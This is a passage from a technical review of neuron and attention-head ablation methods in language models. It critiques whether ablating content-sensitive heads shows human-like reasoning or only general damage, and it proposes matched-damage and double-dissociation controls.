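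Tests of sufficiency also favour units late in the model. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the score of "Prize". Inserting the head's output alone into another prompt doesn't restore the answer, but inserting the neuron's activation does, because it already reflects the head's output. A head that only writes out a finished answer would therefore pass a test of sufficiency easily, whether or not it represents anything about north and south.

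A unit can also be necessary for a task because it is necessary for nearly everything. Li and Subramani found sets of heads and MLP blocks for six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science questions. To measure necessity, they compared the damage from zeroing each set with the damage from zeroing a random set that had the same number of components of each type:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{random set ablated}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{task set ablated}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{intact}}}$$

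Most of the sets passed this test. But on average, ablating a task's own set lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 points more than ablating another task's set did. With a second method of finding the sets, the gap was 5.4 points. The sets shared many components, mostly whole MLP blocks. Beating a random-unit control therefore doesn't show that units are specific to a task, so claims about what else an ablation changes also need a matched-damage control.

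### Twelve neurons and ten capital cities

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gives an example of a group of neurons that passes the usual tests without carrying the information one would expect. Yavuz gave a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, ten questions about capital cities, each with two options such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". Yavuz measured the answer margin, which is the logit difference between the two letters, and selected 12 neurons from two layers, mainly by how much zeroing each one reduced the margin.

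Zeroing all 12 neurons at the last token of the prompt reduced the margin by 27%. Zeroing 12 random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the group and found that the effects of single neurons added up almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.99$). The pattern held when the questions were worded differently. Zeroing the same 12 neurons on ten new questions reduced the margin by 24%.

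Further tests by Yavuz cast doubt on the natural interpretation of these results, which is that the neurons help the model recall capitals. When Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with the values they took on other capital questions, the margin changed by 0% if the other question had the same correct letter and rose by 1% if it had a different one. Replacing the activations with their average over other capital questions also left the margin unchanged.

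This happens because these neurons have nearly the same activation on every question. Their typical size was 2.53, and they typically differed from their own average by only 0.12. In the table's terms, $b$ is about 20 times as large as $s(x)$, so zeroing a neuron moves it about 20 times as far as setting it to its average. If the effect is proportional to the distance, a replacement that causes a 27% drop at a distance of 2.53 should cause about a 1% drop at a distance of 0.12, and the small deviations should largely cancel because they can have either sign. This is roughly what Yavuz found. The model depends on these neurons being on, but their activations carry no detectable information about whether the question concerns France or Sweden.

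It is less clear what the constant activation does. It may strengthen some later step that compares the options, without determining which option the model chooses. It can't simply be raising the score of the letter A, since that would reduce the margin whenever B was correct. One neuron had the largest effect on all ten questions, and it still did when Yavuz swapped the options.

The way Yavuz selected the neurons makes this result less surprising. In attribution patching, the estimated effect of zeroing a neuron is proportional to its activation, so neurons with large constant activations tend to rank higher. A search for important units by zeroing them is likely to find some of these neurons.

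The result applies only to information that differs between one capital question and another. All the replacement values came from questions about capitals with two lettered options, so the neurons could still carry the information that the prompt is this kind of question. Testing that would require values from other kinds of prompt. The study is also small, and the interventions affected only the last token. But the same control can detect content when neurons carry it. In Yavuz's second study, which used questions that take two steps to answer, values from other questions did disrupt the answers.

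### English neurons that are quiet in English

Zeroing can also miss units that carry content. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) looked for neurons whose activations for one language overlap very little with their activations for six others. It found 188 such neurons for English in Llama 3.1 8B. Zeroing them increased the model's average error on English text (the negative log-likelihood per token) by only 0.011. Replacing each neuron's activation with its average over the other six languages increased the error by 1.466, which is equivalent to cutting the typical probability of the correct next token by about 77%.

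These neurons are already close to zero on English text. Their mean activation was 0.05 in English and 0.69 in the other languages, and 70% of them had a negative mean in English. For the typical neuron, zero was about half a standard deviation from the English mean, while the average for the other languages was about 1.6 standard deviations from it. Zeroing the neurons on an English sentence therefore leaves them within their normal range for English.

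The two results are about different requirements. English text doesn't require these neurons to be active, but it does require them not to be active in the way they are for French or Japanese. Their inactivity seems to signal English. An experiment on generated text supports this. The researchers tried to switch the model from English into other languages by changing a set of English neurons together with neurons for the target language. When the English neurons had a negative mean in English, 75% of outputs were in the intended language, compared with only 15% when they had a positive mean.

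Inserting another language's average is a form of spoofing, and the harm it did depended on which neurons were changed, not only on the size of the change. To test this, the researchers moved random neurons from the same layers by the same number of standard deviations. Averaged over the seven languages, the error rose by 0.013, compared with 1.198 for the selected neurons, and changing the random neurons affected other languages just as much as the target language.

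The distance between zero and a neuron's normal range doesn't explain every difference between zeroing neurons and inserting their average. Zeroing the 616 Spanish neurons increased the error by 0.165, while inserting their average activations on the other languages increased it by 1.843, even though those activations had a mean of about −0.01, which is almost zero. A possible reason is that −0.01 is an average over neurons, and a few of them may be strongly active in every language except Spanish.

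### Matching the replacement to the claim

Zhang and Nanda (2023) had already shown in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* that results depend on the method. They compared two ways of altering a prompt before patching: adding random noise to the vectors for its key words, and swapping those words for similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" for "The Colosseum". In GPT-2 XL, noise made the early-to-middle MLP layers look two to five times as important for recalling facts as word swaps did. On the problem about two people, the two methods identified different heads. Noise also seemed to disturb the mechanism itself. Heads that normally put 58% of their attention on the correct name now put 26% on one name and 21% on the other.

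The choice of metric also mattered. Some heads make the correct answer less likely, so patching them should lower its probability. But if the altered prompt has already reduced that probability to 3%, it can fall by at most three more points, and the effect is easy to miss. The logit difference has no such lower limit. Accuracy doesn't register changes that don't flip an answer. In Yavuz's study, losing 27% of the margin still leaves the correct letter ahead, so a researcher who measured only accuracy would probably have found no effect of zeroing the 12 neurons. Zhang and Nanda recommend word swaps and the logit difference where possible, and they say their concern about unnatural activations applies to ablation in general.

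Researchers need two controls to show that a unit carries a piece of content. The first is to make the same change to random units, which tests whether the effect is particular to the selected units. The random units should move about as far from their normal values as the selected ones do, because zeroing a neuron that is already near zero has no effect, whatever its function. The second is a content-matched replacement, which swaps the unit's activation for its value on a prompt that differs only in the content at issue. For the painting in Ali's problem, this would be the unit's activation on the same problem with a mountain in place of the painting. Yavuz's neurons pass the first test but fail the second.

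Studdiford and Lupyan used content-matched prompts to sort attention heads, then ablated the heads by setting their outputs to zero. This removes a head's entire output, including any part that is the same for paintings and mountains. Zero and mean ablation often give similar results for attention heads, so the choice may matter little, but their materials would allow a more direct test. Replacing a head's output with its average over all 16 nouns in one scenario would remove its information about the noun and keep the rest. If the model's answers then tracked the human ones less closely, and doing the same to random heads made no difference, the lost information about content would be the most likely cause.

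## Did ablating content-sensitive heads remove human-likeness or just damage the model?

Studdiford and Lupyan found that ablating content-sensitive heads reduced the fit to human responses more than ablating random heads did. This could mean that content-sensitive heads make models answer like people, or just that removing these heads damages the model more. The fit is the correlation, across test items, between a model's logit difference and the share of people who answer correctly, so any damage that makes the model's answers noisier lowers it.

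### How damage lowers a correlation

Suppose six versions of the compass problem differ only in the noun, and the share of people who answer correctly ranges from 90% for a city to 40% for a painting. The invented numbers below are a model's logit differences before ablation and after three kinds of ablation.

| | People correct | Intact model | Unrelated noise added | Everything halved | Noun information removed |
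|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 90% | 5 | 7 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Mountain | 80% | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 |
| House | 70% | 3 | 4 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Statue | 60% | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2.4 |
| Vase | 50% | 1 | −2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Painting | 40% | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Average logit difference | | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| Fit (correlation) | | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Slope (logits per 10 points of human accuracy) | | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

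In the noise column, the ablation shifts each answer by an amount that has nothing to do with how people respond. The fit falls from 1 to 0.62, even though the model still has everything that made it resemble people. In general, if the noise is unrelated to both the original answers and the human ones,

$$r_{\text{after}} = \frac{r_{\text{before}}}{\sqrt{1 + \sigma^2_{\text{noise}} / \sigma^2_{\text{intact}}}}$$

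where $\sigma^2_{\text{intact}}$ is the variance of the intact model's logit differences across items and $\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$ is the variance of the noise. In the June version of the paper, the best-fitting open-weight model had a correlation of about 0.54 with human accuracy. Noise with the same variance as the model's own logit differences would lower this to 0.38.

Studdiford and Lupyan's conclusion corresponds to the last column, where the ablation removes the differences between nouns that matched the human ones. The correlation falls in both the noise column and the last column, but the slope falls only in the last. Reporting the slope alongside the correlation would therefore help distinguish these cases without new experiments. It wouldn't be conclusive, because real damage probably both adds noise and weakens the model's preferences, which would lower both numbers.

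### Accuracy after ablation

The October version also compares accuracy, defined as the average logit difference, after the two kinds of ablation. Across the 15 models, removing content-sensitive heads lowered accuracy by an estimated 0.258 more than removing random heads did. We would expect this result if content-sensitive heads are more important to the models in general.

In one model, Gemma 4 12B, the gap seems to go the other way. Accuracy was higher after removing content-sensitive heads than after removing random ones, by an estimated 0.651, assuming that all the paper's accuracy tables use the same sign convention. The items that differ only in one noun show the same pattern. This suggests a specific effect in that model rather than general damage, because removing a head that causes human-like mistakes should make the model both more accurate and less like people.

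However, the average logit difference is a poor measure of damage. In the invented example, noise reduced the fit without changing the average, and halving every answer lowered only the average. The average can even rise when a model gets worse. In the June version, Gemma 3 27B had a logit difference of about −25 on "Milwaukee is North of Ali. Ali turns around", which strongly favours the wrong answer. Damage that pulled all the model's logit differences towards zero would raise the average on items like this one. Over the whole test, its average was only 3.5, although single items ranged from at least −33 to 38.5.

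The percentage of correct answers is a poor substitute. The June paper includes Gemma 3 27B before and after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. The two versions chose the right answer about equally often (54% and 53%), but the untuned model's logit differences explained 0.1% of the variance in human accuracy, while the tuned model's explained 29%. A researcher who checked only the percentage correct would have judged the two versions equally capable and had no reason to expect such a difference in fit.

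The untuned model also had much weaker preferences, with an average logit difference of 0.19. Of the 21 open-weight models, the four with an average above 1 had the best fit, and none of the other 17 explained more than 6% of the variance in human accuracy.

These models had to read an instruction and choose between "Option A" and "Option B", so a possible explanation is that many of them handled the format badly. Ablation could cause the same problem. If removing hundreds of heads made a tuned model worse at following the instruction, its preferences would become weak and erratic, and most of the fit would disappear even if the model still distinguished paintings from cities as people do.

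The pooled result for 15 models therefore leaves general damage as a serious possibility, while the result for Gemma 4 12B is some evidence against it in that model. I would give more weight to the pooled result, since one model in 15 can easily be an exception. Neither result shows how much of the lost fit is due to damage.

### What the random heads rule out

Studdiford and Lupyan's main defence against the damage explanation is the comparison with random heads. It rules out the simplest version, in which removing any set of heads of that size has the same effect. But content-sensitive heads could still matter more to the model for reasons unrelated to human-likeness.

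Some of the difference between the effects of ablating content-sensitive heads and random heads could come from which layers the heads are in. Studdiford and Lupyan report that content-sensitive heads tend to be in earlier layers, and they don't mention matching the random heads by layer. In a 40-layer model, zeroing a head in layer 5 changes the input to 35 later layers, while zeroing one in layer 38 changes the input to only two.

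The June results suggest that the relationship between depth and damage isn't that simple. When Studdiford and Lupyan zeroed heads one at a time in two Gemma 2 models, the heads with the largest effects on the answer were generally in the middle layers. But we can't infer much from this about removing hundreds of heads together, because each disturbed layer passes its errors on to the next.

The sorting method creates another imbalance. Inactive heads rank in the middle, so they stay in the pool from which the random heads come. The method selects content-sensitive heads because they seem to affect the answer, so we would expect removing them to do more damage than removing random heads, even if people's answers had nothing to do with content.

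The control also becomes less random as the ablations get larger. Studdiford and Lupyan removed up to half of a model's heads and drew the random control heads from the rest. If the content-sensitive set is half of the heads, a control of equal size must be the other half, which includes all the most structure-sensitive heads.

### Three units that disable a 72-billion-parameter model

*The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example of how little a comparison with random units can show. The researchers looked for the smallest set of units whose removal wrecks a model. They added random noise to the input 100 times, ranked units by how much their activations changed, and then zeroed them cumulatively from the top until the model's perplexity rose at least tenfold. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is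 as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

Zeroing between 3 and 45 units was enough to damage each of the 21 models tested. Zeroing three units in Qwen2.5 72B raised its perplexity from 10 to about 22,400, and zeroing seven in Llama 3.3 70B raised it from 5 to about 3.9 million. Those two models and a third of similar size scored zero on all seven benchmarks, which included mathematics, programming, science and factual questions. Zeroing up to 1,000 random units had only modest effects.

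If a researcher had ablated the three units in Qwen2.5 72B and tested the model only on mathematics, its score would have fallen to zero, while ablating random units would have had little effect. The researcher might then have mistaken the three units for mathematics neurons. Researchers could make the same mistake with fit to human responses, because a model that can no longer process text won't have difficulty with the same problems as people do.

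Most of the units in this study belong to the last step of an MLP block, so the study doesn't show that attention heads are equally fragile. But a large drop and a harmless random control can both occur even when the targeted ablation has completely destroyed the model's function.

### The June and October versions

In the June version, Studdiford and Lupyan avoided this problem because they never measured the fit of an ablated model. After finding the most influential heads by ablation, they ran the intact model and used those heads' attention patterns to predict how many people would get each item right. They summarised each pattern by its entropy, which is higher when a head spreads its attention more evenly.

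A statistical model explained 35% of the variance in human accuracy using the type of problem, the question format and several measures of how common or predictable the wording was. Adding the 11 most influential attention heads raised this to 41%. But when Studdiford and Lupyan used attention patterns alone, those heads did not predict human accuracy significantly better than random sets of 11 heads from the same language model.

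One reason may be that attention patterns depend on the length and wording of the prompt, which affect every head. On the items that differ only in one noun, a head's influence on the answer had a correlation of 0.11 with how well it predicted human accuracy, so influence accounted for about 1% of the variation between heads in predictive power. The June results give little reason to think that the heads that most influence the model's answers have a special connection to human responses.

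The October version reverses the order by selecting heads for their response to content and then ablating them. This is a more direct test because it measures whether the model still resembles people without these heads. It also covers 15 models, while the June ablations covered two.

In the new order, Studdiford and Lupyan no longer start with the most influential heads, so the October ablations don't show that the heads that matter most for answers are sensitive to content. Removing content-sensitive heads first is also likely to change the fit, because these heads are supposed to be the ones that make logit differences vary between nouns, and fit depends on how logit differences vary between items. But the fit didn't have to fall, since removing this variation would have raised it if the variation had been unlike that in people.

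### Comparing ablations that do equal damage

Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) faced the same difficulty with brain recordings in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*. They used six language models to predict the brain activity of 112 people who listened to *The Little Prince* in English, Chinese or French. When they zeroed a small set of parameters important for all three languages, the correlation between predicted and recorded activity fell by an average of 60%. But in Qwen2.5 7B, the same intervention raised perplexity from 6.75 to about 3.8 million.

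Cui and colleagues included a random control, and the losses were concentrated in brain areas involved in language, but they acknowledge that general damage could explain part of the result. They recommend removing different amounts and comparing interventions that harm language modelling equally.

Studdiford and Lupyan's experiment could use the same approach. A researcher would remove 1% of heads, then 2%, 5% and so on, and record both the fit to human responses and the perplexity on ordinary text each time. Doing this for content-sensitive and random heads gives two curves. The specific effect at damage level $d$ is the gap between them:

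$$E(d) = r_{\text{random}}(d) - r_{\text{content}}(d)$$

If fit to human responses is about the same after removing content-sensitive heads as after removing random heads at the same perplexity, general damage is enough to explain the lost fit. If it is lower after removing content-sensitive heads, their removal has a more specific effect. Random removal would probably need more heads to reach the same perplexity, which is fine because the comparison only requires equal damage.

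The steps between doses need to be small. Qin and colleagues tested every subset of the four critical units in Llama 3.2 1B, which had a perplexity of 17.9 when intact. Zeroing any one unit raised perplexity to at most 18.5, zeroing any three raised it to at most 24.9, and zeroing all four raised it to about 1.6 million. A researcher who tried only a small dose and a large one could easily miss a threshold like this and compare a model just below it with one just above it.

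Perplexity isn't a neutral measure either, because predicting ordinary text depends heavily on what the text is about. Content-sensitive heads may therefore be especially important for it, in which case matching on perplexity would count some of the loss of content as general damage. A gap that remained after matching would be strong evidence for a specific effect, but finding no gap would be harder to interpret.

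The random heads should also come from the same layers as the content-sensitive ones and have similar effects on the answer when ablated individually. This is only feasible when ablating a small number of heads. If most heads in the early layers are content-sensitive, there won't be enough others in those layers to match them.

An ablation should do less general damage if, instead of zeroing a head's output, it replaces it with the head's output for another noun or, better, its average output over all 16 nouns in the scenario. If the heads carry the content that makes models resemble people, averaging should make the model's answers to those nouns more alike, as in the last column of the invented example. There is no reason to expect general damage to do the same unless it also weakens the model's preferences overall.

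### Double dissociation

Even when ablations are perfectly matched on perplexity, fit to human responses may be unusually easy to disrupt. Neuropsychologists face a similar problem when a brain injury impairs one ability and spares another, because the impaired ability may just be harder. They look for a double dissociation, in which one injury impairs the first ability more and a different injury impairs the second more.

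This pattern is hard to explain by general damage. If the ablations differed only in how much overall damage they did, and more damage always meant lower scores on both tests, then the ablation that lowered the first score more would also lower the second score more. A single scale of damage can't account for ablation A lowering the first score more while ablation B lowers the second score more.

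Cui and colleagues found this kind of pattern when they zeroed parameters that were important for one language. In Mistral 8B, predictions of brain activity worsened more when the removed parameters matched the listeners' native language than when they didn't. If one set of parameters had been more important overall, removing it should have harmed predictions most for all three groups of listeners (English, French and Chinese). The separation was partial, because removing English or French parameters affected predictions for both English and French listeners more than for Chinese listeners.

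For attention heads, the second test would have to be one that a model can pass only by using the structure of the problem. Studdiford and Lupyan's materials already contain suitable pairs. In one, soup is on the stove and Ali turns on the stove, so the soup gets warmer. In the other, the soup is on the table, so it gets colder. A model that only associates stoves with warmth would answer "warmer" both times. Its use of the soup's location is measurable as

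$$S = \big(\ell_{\text{warmer}} - \ell_{\text{colder}}\big)_{\text{stove}} - \big(\ell_{\text{warmer}} - \ell_{\text{colder}}\big)_{\text{table}}$$

where $\ell$ is a logit. A general preference for "warmer" cancels out, so $S$ is zero if the model ignores the location.

If the two groups of heads have separate functions, removing structure-sensitive heads should lower $S$ more than removing content-sensitive heads does, and removing content-sensitive heads should do more to lower the fit to human responses across nouns. The ablations would still have to match by layer, because damage to early and late layers might affect the two tests differently even if neither group has the function its label suggests.

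Not finding this pattern wouldn't refute Studdiford and Lupyan's broader theory. They think models represent relations differently for different content. If they're right, many heads may carry both structure and content, and removing those heads would lower both scores. But general damage would also lower both scores, so the ablations couldn't support the theory either.

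## What have neuron ablations shown in language experiments designed for humans?

Several groups have given language models tasks that psychologists and neuroscientists use to separate one human ability from another, then ablated the units that seemed to matter most. They found small sets of units whose removal harms performance far more than removing random ones. In the largest study, the neurons that matter for grammar are mostly different from those that matter for formal reasoning. Unlike Studdiford and Lupyan, most of these groups didn't measure how closely a model's responses matched people's on each item, so their results are better evidence of which units support an ability than of why a model's mistakes resemble people's.

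### Shapes, names and verbs in GPT-2 XL

Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Language Competence Neurons*, ran an early test on GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, and published it at the COLING conference in 2025. They used three tasks, which they also gave to people online:

- **Sound and shape.** Words like "maluma" sound round to most people, and words like "takete" sound spiky. People chose the round shape for 83% of the round-sounding words and 37% of the spiky-sounding ones.
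- **Sound and gender.** An invented name that ends in a vowel is more likely to sound female. After openings such as "Although Pelcra was sick", people treated the person as female 54% of the time, compared with 7% for names like "Pelcrad".
- **Implicit causality.** After "Gary scared Anna because", people expect to hear something about Gary, but after "Gary feared Anna because", they expect to hear about Anna. People attributed the cause to the subject of the sentence 93% of the time with verbs like "scare" and 14% with verbs like "fear".

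Duan and colleagues used half of the items in each task to find influential neurons and the other half to test them. They scored each neuron by its activation times the gradient of the logit difference, added up over items, which is the attribution-patching estimate for zeroing the neuron. The logit difference here is the score for the answer that fits the human pattern minus the score for the other answer. They then zeroed or doubled the top 5 and top 50 neurons, and did the same to random neurons. These are the average logit differences they report for the test items:

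| | Intact | Top 5 zeroed | Top 50 zeroed | Random 5 / 50 zeroed | Top 5 doubled | Top 50 doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and gender | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.03 | 0.52 / 0.52 | 0.74 | 1.13 |
| Implicit causality | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.60 / 0.57 | 1.14 | 3.47 |
| Sound and shape | 0.13 | −0.06 | 0.01 | −0.15 / −0.12 | −0.25 | −0.38 |

The evidence is strongest for implicit causality. The intact model clearly showed the effect, and zeroing 50 of its roughly 300,000 neurons almost abolished it. Doubling the same neurons raised the logit difference from 0.60 to 3.47, which raises the probability of the expected answer from about 65% to 97% if only the two options count. Doubling added about five times as much as zeroing took away, which wouldn't happen if each neuron contributed separately. This is probably because some of the 50 neurons feed into others, so the effects of doubling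 them compound.

Zeroing the top 50 neurons reduced the effect from 0.60 to 0.04. The p-value of .065 tests whether the remaining 0.04 differs from zero, so it doesn't cast doubt on the drop, but 32 items weren't enough to tell whether a small effect remained. The gender task provides weaker evidence because it had only 16 test items and the intact model's own effect fell just short of significance (p = .053). The fall from 0.51 to 0.34 in that task is also small compared with the standard deviation between items, which was above 1.

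Duan and colleagues conclude from the shape task that a model without an ability has no specialised neurons for it. But they seem to have mixed up some numbers, because the t-statistic they give for each half of the items matches the mean and spread of the other half. The intact model's score on the test items was therefore probably −0.15, not 0.13. This would explain why zeroing five random neurons seems to change the score so much in this task but not in the other two. If the score did start at −0.15, zeroing the top neurons moves it to about zero and doubling them moves it further from zero, much as in the other tasks. These neurons would then influence the choice between the two options without favouring the human answer. With only 20 items, though, all of these differences could be noise.

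A bigger limitation is that Duan and colleagues didn't test the neurons from one task on the others. The implicit causality task is a choice between "he" and "she", and the gender task probably is too. Neurons that help produce pronouns could therefore rank highly in both, even if they have nothing to do with causes or the sounds of names. Consistent with this explanation, zeroing the top 50 neurons for implicit causality reduced the standard deviation of the scores across items from 0.39 to 0.14, so the model had hardly any preference between the pronouns on most items.

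### Sentences against non-words

Neuroscientists find a person's language areas with a localizer, a test that compares brain activity while the person reads sentences with activity while they read strings of made-up words. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) used the same localizer on 18 models, with 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 made-up words. They labelled a unit "language-selective" if it was among the 1% that most reliably responded more to the sentences than to the made-up words.

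The units are coordinates of the residual stream after each layer, not MLP neurons. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and a residual stream with 4,096 coordinates, which gives 131,072 units, so the top 1% is 1,310 units. Ablating a unit does more than silence a single neuron, because the unit holds the sum of everything earlier layers have added to that coordinate.

AlKhamissi and colleagues ablated the language-selective units in ten of the models. In one of their tests, BLiMP, a model picks the grammatical sentence from each of thousands of pairs, so guessing gives 50%. Average accuracy fell from 83% to 59% without the language-selective units, but only to 81% without an equal number of random units. Given the prompt "The quick brown fox", Llama 3.1 8B continued with "of An O of An O of" when the language-selective units were ablated and "jumps over the lazy dog" when random units were ablated.

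Ablation affected some models more than others. Ablating 46 units in Gemma 2B cut its score on another grammar test, SyntaxGym, from 80% to 38%, while ablating 163 units in Llama 3.1 8B had no effect on its score.

Units are called "language-selective" if they respond more strongly to sentences than to strings of non-words. Sentences have both familiar words and grammar, while strings of non-words have neither, so this comparison doesn't separate content from structure. AlKhamissi and colleagues tested the two separately with scrambled real words and with grammatical sentences made from invented words. The units responded most to ordinary sentences, as human language areas do, so the ablations can't show whether the models failed because they lost the words, the grammar or both.

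The ablations also don't show that language is separate from other abilities. People with damage to their language areas can often still do arithmetic or work out what others believe. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that their ablated models can't understand any task presented in words, and these models receive every task in words. EPFL's news item *A step towards understanding machine intelligence the human way* (2025) quotes Martin Schrimpf, one of the paper's senior authors, as saying that the language component "could probably still work well on everything else", though the team hadn't tested this. The paper's account is more convincing. The objection about general damage also applies to the paper's random-unit control.

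AlKhamissi and colleagues also used the intact models' units to predict brain activity in people reading sentences. When they used only 0.03% of a model's units, language-selective units predicted it better than random ones. With 0.5% or 1%, they found no significant difference. Information that predicts brain activity is therefore widespread in these models, even if the localizer finds units where it is concentrated.

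Localizers for other abilities worked less well. AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for mathematics units by comparing hard sums with easy ones, and for units involved in reasoning about other minds by comparing ten stories about false beliefs with ten about outdated photographs. Removing the mathematics units from Phi-3.5 Mini lowered its score on a mathematics test from 40% to 32%, while removing random units didn't lower it. In Qwen2.5 3B, removing either set lowered the score from 49% to between 39% and 40%.

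*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, had more negative results. It tested 11 language models and 5 models that also process images. Removing the top 1% of units for mathematics or for reasoning about other minds did no significantly greater harm than removing random units. On one mathematics test, removing the units least active during mathematics did the most harm. On all three tests of reasoning about other minds, removing the mathematics units did more harm than removing the units for that reasoning.

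The localizer sorts units by activation alone, so it may have selected units that the models don't rely on. The language localizer may have worked better because the contrast between sentences and gibberish is so large.

### Four kinds of task in six large models

Han and colleagues selected neurons by their estimated effect on the model's answer. They tested six models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, on 46 tasks of four kinds: language (mostly grammar), formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. They chose these kinds because each corresponds to a different network in the human brain.

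Each task consists of minimal pairs with different answers, such as "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =". Han and colleagues used attribution patching to find the 0.1% of MLP neurons that most supported the right answer in each task, which was between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model. They then measured the overlap between the sets for every two tasks:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

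The average overlap was 12.9% between tasks of the same kind and 3.0% between tasks of different kinds. For two sets of 2,000 neurons, this means about 460 and 120 shared neurons, while two random sets of that size would share about two. The four kinds of task therefore involve largely different neurons, but still share far more than expected by chance.

For the ablations, Han and colleagues took the neurons selected on one task and tested them on another. They ran the second task with those neurons' activations replaced by their values on the other version of the same problem. This avoids the difficulty with Yavuz's capital-city neurons, because a neuron that has the same activation in both versions stays as it was. Accuracy fell by the following number of percentage points:

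| | Tasks | Neurons from another task of this kind | Effect of this kind's neurons on other kinds | Effect of other kinds' neurons on this kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal | 20 | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical | 9 | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social | 9 | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

This is a much stronger control than ablating random neurons, because all the sets are the same size and each matters for some task. Ablating language neurons harms language and leaves reasoning almost intact, while ablating reasoning neurons does the reverse. General damage can't easily produce this double dissociation. Differences in depth are also unlikely to explain the separation between the three kinds of reasoning, because their neurons are concentrated in the same middle-to-late layers.

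Han and colleagues report an average drop of 25.9 points for pairs of tasks of the same kind, compared with 2.5 points for pairs of different kinds. The 25.9-point average mostly reflects formal reasoning, which supplies 380 of the 580 same-kind pairs. Giving the four kinds equal weight lowers it to about 19 points. The difference for social reasoning wasn't statistically significant in either direction (p = .074 and .146).

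As with the language neurons, accuracy drops much less when the replacement values aren't misleading. In Qwen2.5 32B, replacing physical-reasoning neurons with values from the opposite problem lowered accuracy on other physical tasks by 14.9 points, but replacing them with their average activations lowered it by only 1.8. For social reasoning, the drops were 5.6 and 1.9 points. So changing these neurons can push the model towards a wrong answer, but removing the information they carry usually has little effect on accuracy.

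The separation also depends on how many neurons are selected, since the most influential neurons are fairly specialised and the rest are much less so. When Han and colleagues selected 5% of neurons rather than 0.1%, the overlap was 14.1% between tasks of the same kind and 10.2% between tasks of different kinds. Replacing that many neurons in Qwen2.5 32B lowered accuracy by 43 points on tasks of the same kind and 17 points on others.

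Han and colleagues tested whether subject matter could explain the four groups. Physical tasks mention objects and social tasks mention people, so neurons that are sensitive to content could produce the same groups even if they played no part in reasoning. They grouped the tasks by the similarity of their prompts and compared the result with the grouping by shared neurons. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the four kinds of task and 0 is chance, grouping by shared neurons scored 0.78, while the best measure of similarity in meaning scored 0.39. After a statistical correction for similarity, two tasks of the same kind still shared more neurons than two tasks of different kinds, although this effect was much smaller when the correction used whole-sentence meanings than when it used other measures.

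Subject matter is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern. However, the comparison used only the prompts, not the answers. Han and colleagues scored neurons at the last token before the answer, and the answer is a number in most of the arithmetic tasks and many of the programming tasks, so some of the shared neurons may just help the model write numbers. The two prompts in every minimal pair also have different correct answers, as in Studdiford and Lupyan's structure swaps, so the experiment doesn't show whether the neurons would respond in the same way to a painting and a mountain.

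The comparison with the brain is less direct than the ablations. Han and colleagues assigned tasks to brain networks based on what neuroscientists know about each network, and many of the tasks have never been tested on people in a scanner. The models divide the tasks roughly as neuroscientists would, but it is still uncertain whether human brains divide these particular tasks that way.

This study's results can be reconciled with AlKhamissi and colleagues' finding that removing language units destroyed performance on every task, because the two groups selected different units. AlKhamissi and colleagues selected units that respond to sentences and not to gibberish, which may be necessary for reading any prompt. This study selected neurons that help a model with grammar, such as choosing between "is" and "are", and a model can lose those and still solve an equation.

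### Chinese and English neurons

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, tested how well several parallels between brains and language models hold across 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. In one test, they looked for neurons that matter more for Chinese or for English. They used 44 sentences with the same meanings in both languages, 32 for selecting neurons and 12 for testing them. They ranked neurons by activation times gradient, much as Duan and colleagues did, zeroed the top ones for each language, and measured how much the loss (the model's average error in predicting the next token) rose on both languages.

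Let $Z$ be the ablation of Chinese-selective neurons, $E$ the ablation of English-selective neurons, and $\Delta$ the rise in loss. The selectivity of each ablation is the extra harm it does to its own language:

$$S_{\text{zh}} = \Delta_{\text{zh}}(Z) - \Delta_{\text{en}}(Z), \qquad S_{\text{en}} = \Delta_{\text{en}}(E) - \Delta_{\text{zh}}(E)$$

All 17 models showed significantly positive selectivity for Chinese. Only five showed the full double dissociation, because selectivity for English was indistinguishable from zero in the other 12.

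Wu and colleagues also added the two numbers together, and the sum was significantly positive in every model. A positive sum can arise even if neither group of neurons is specific to a language, so their conclusion that each ablation hurts its target language more than the other language in every model doesn't follow. Suppose removing the first group does 10 units of general damage and removing the second does 5. If each unit raises the loss by 1 on Chinese and 0.1 on English, $S_{\text{zh}}$ is 9 and $S_{\text{en}}$ is −4.5, so the sum is positive. The estimates for Llama 3.1 70B are very similar, at 8.8 and −4.2. Many of these models may simply be more easily damaged on Chinese than on English.

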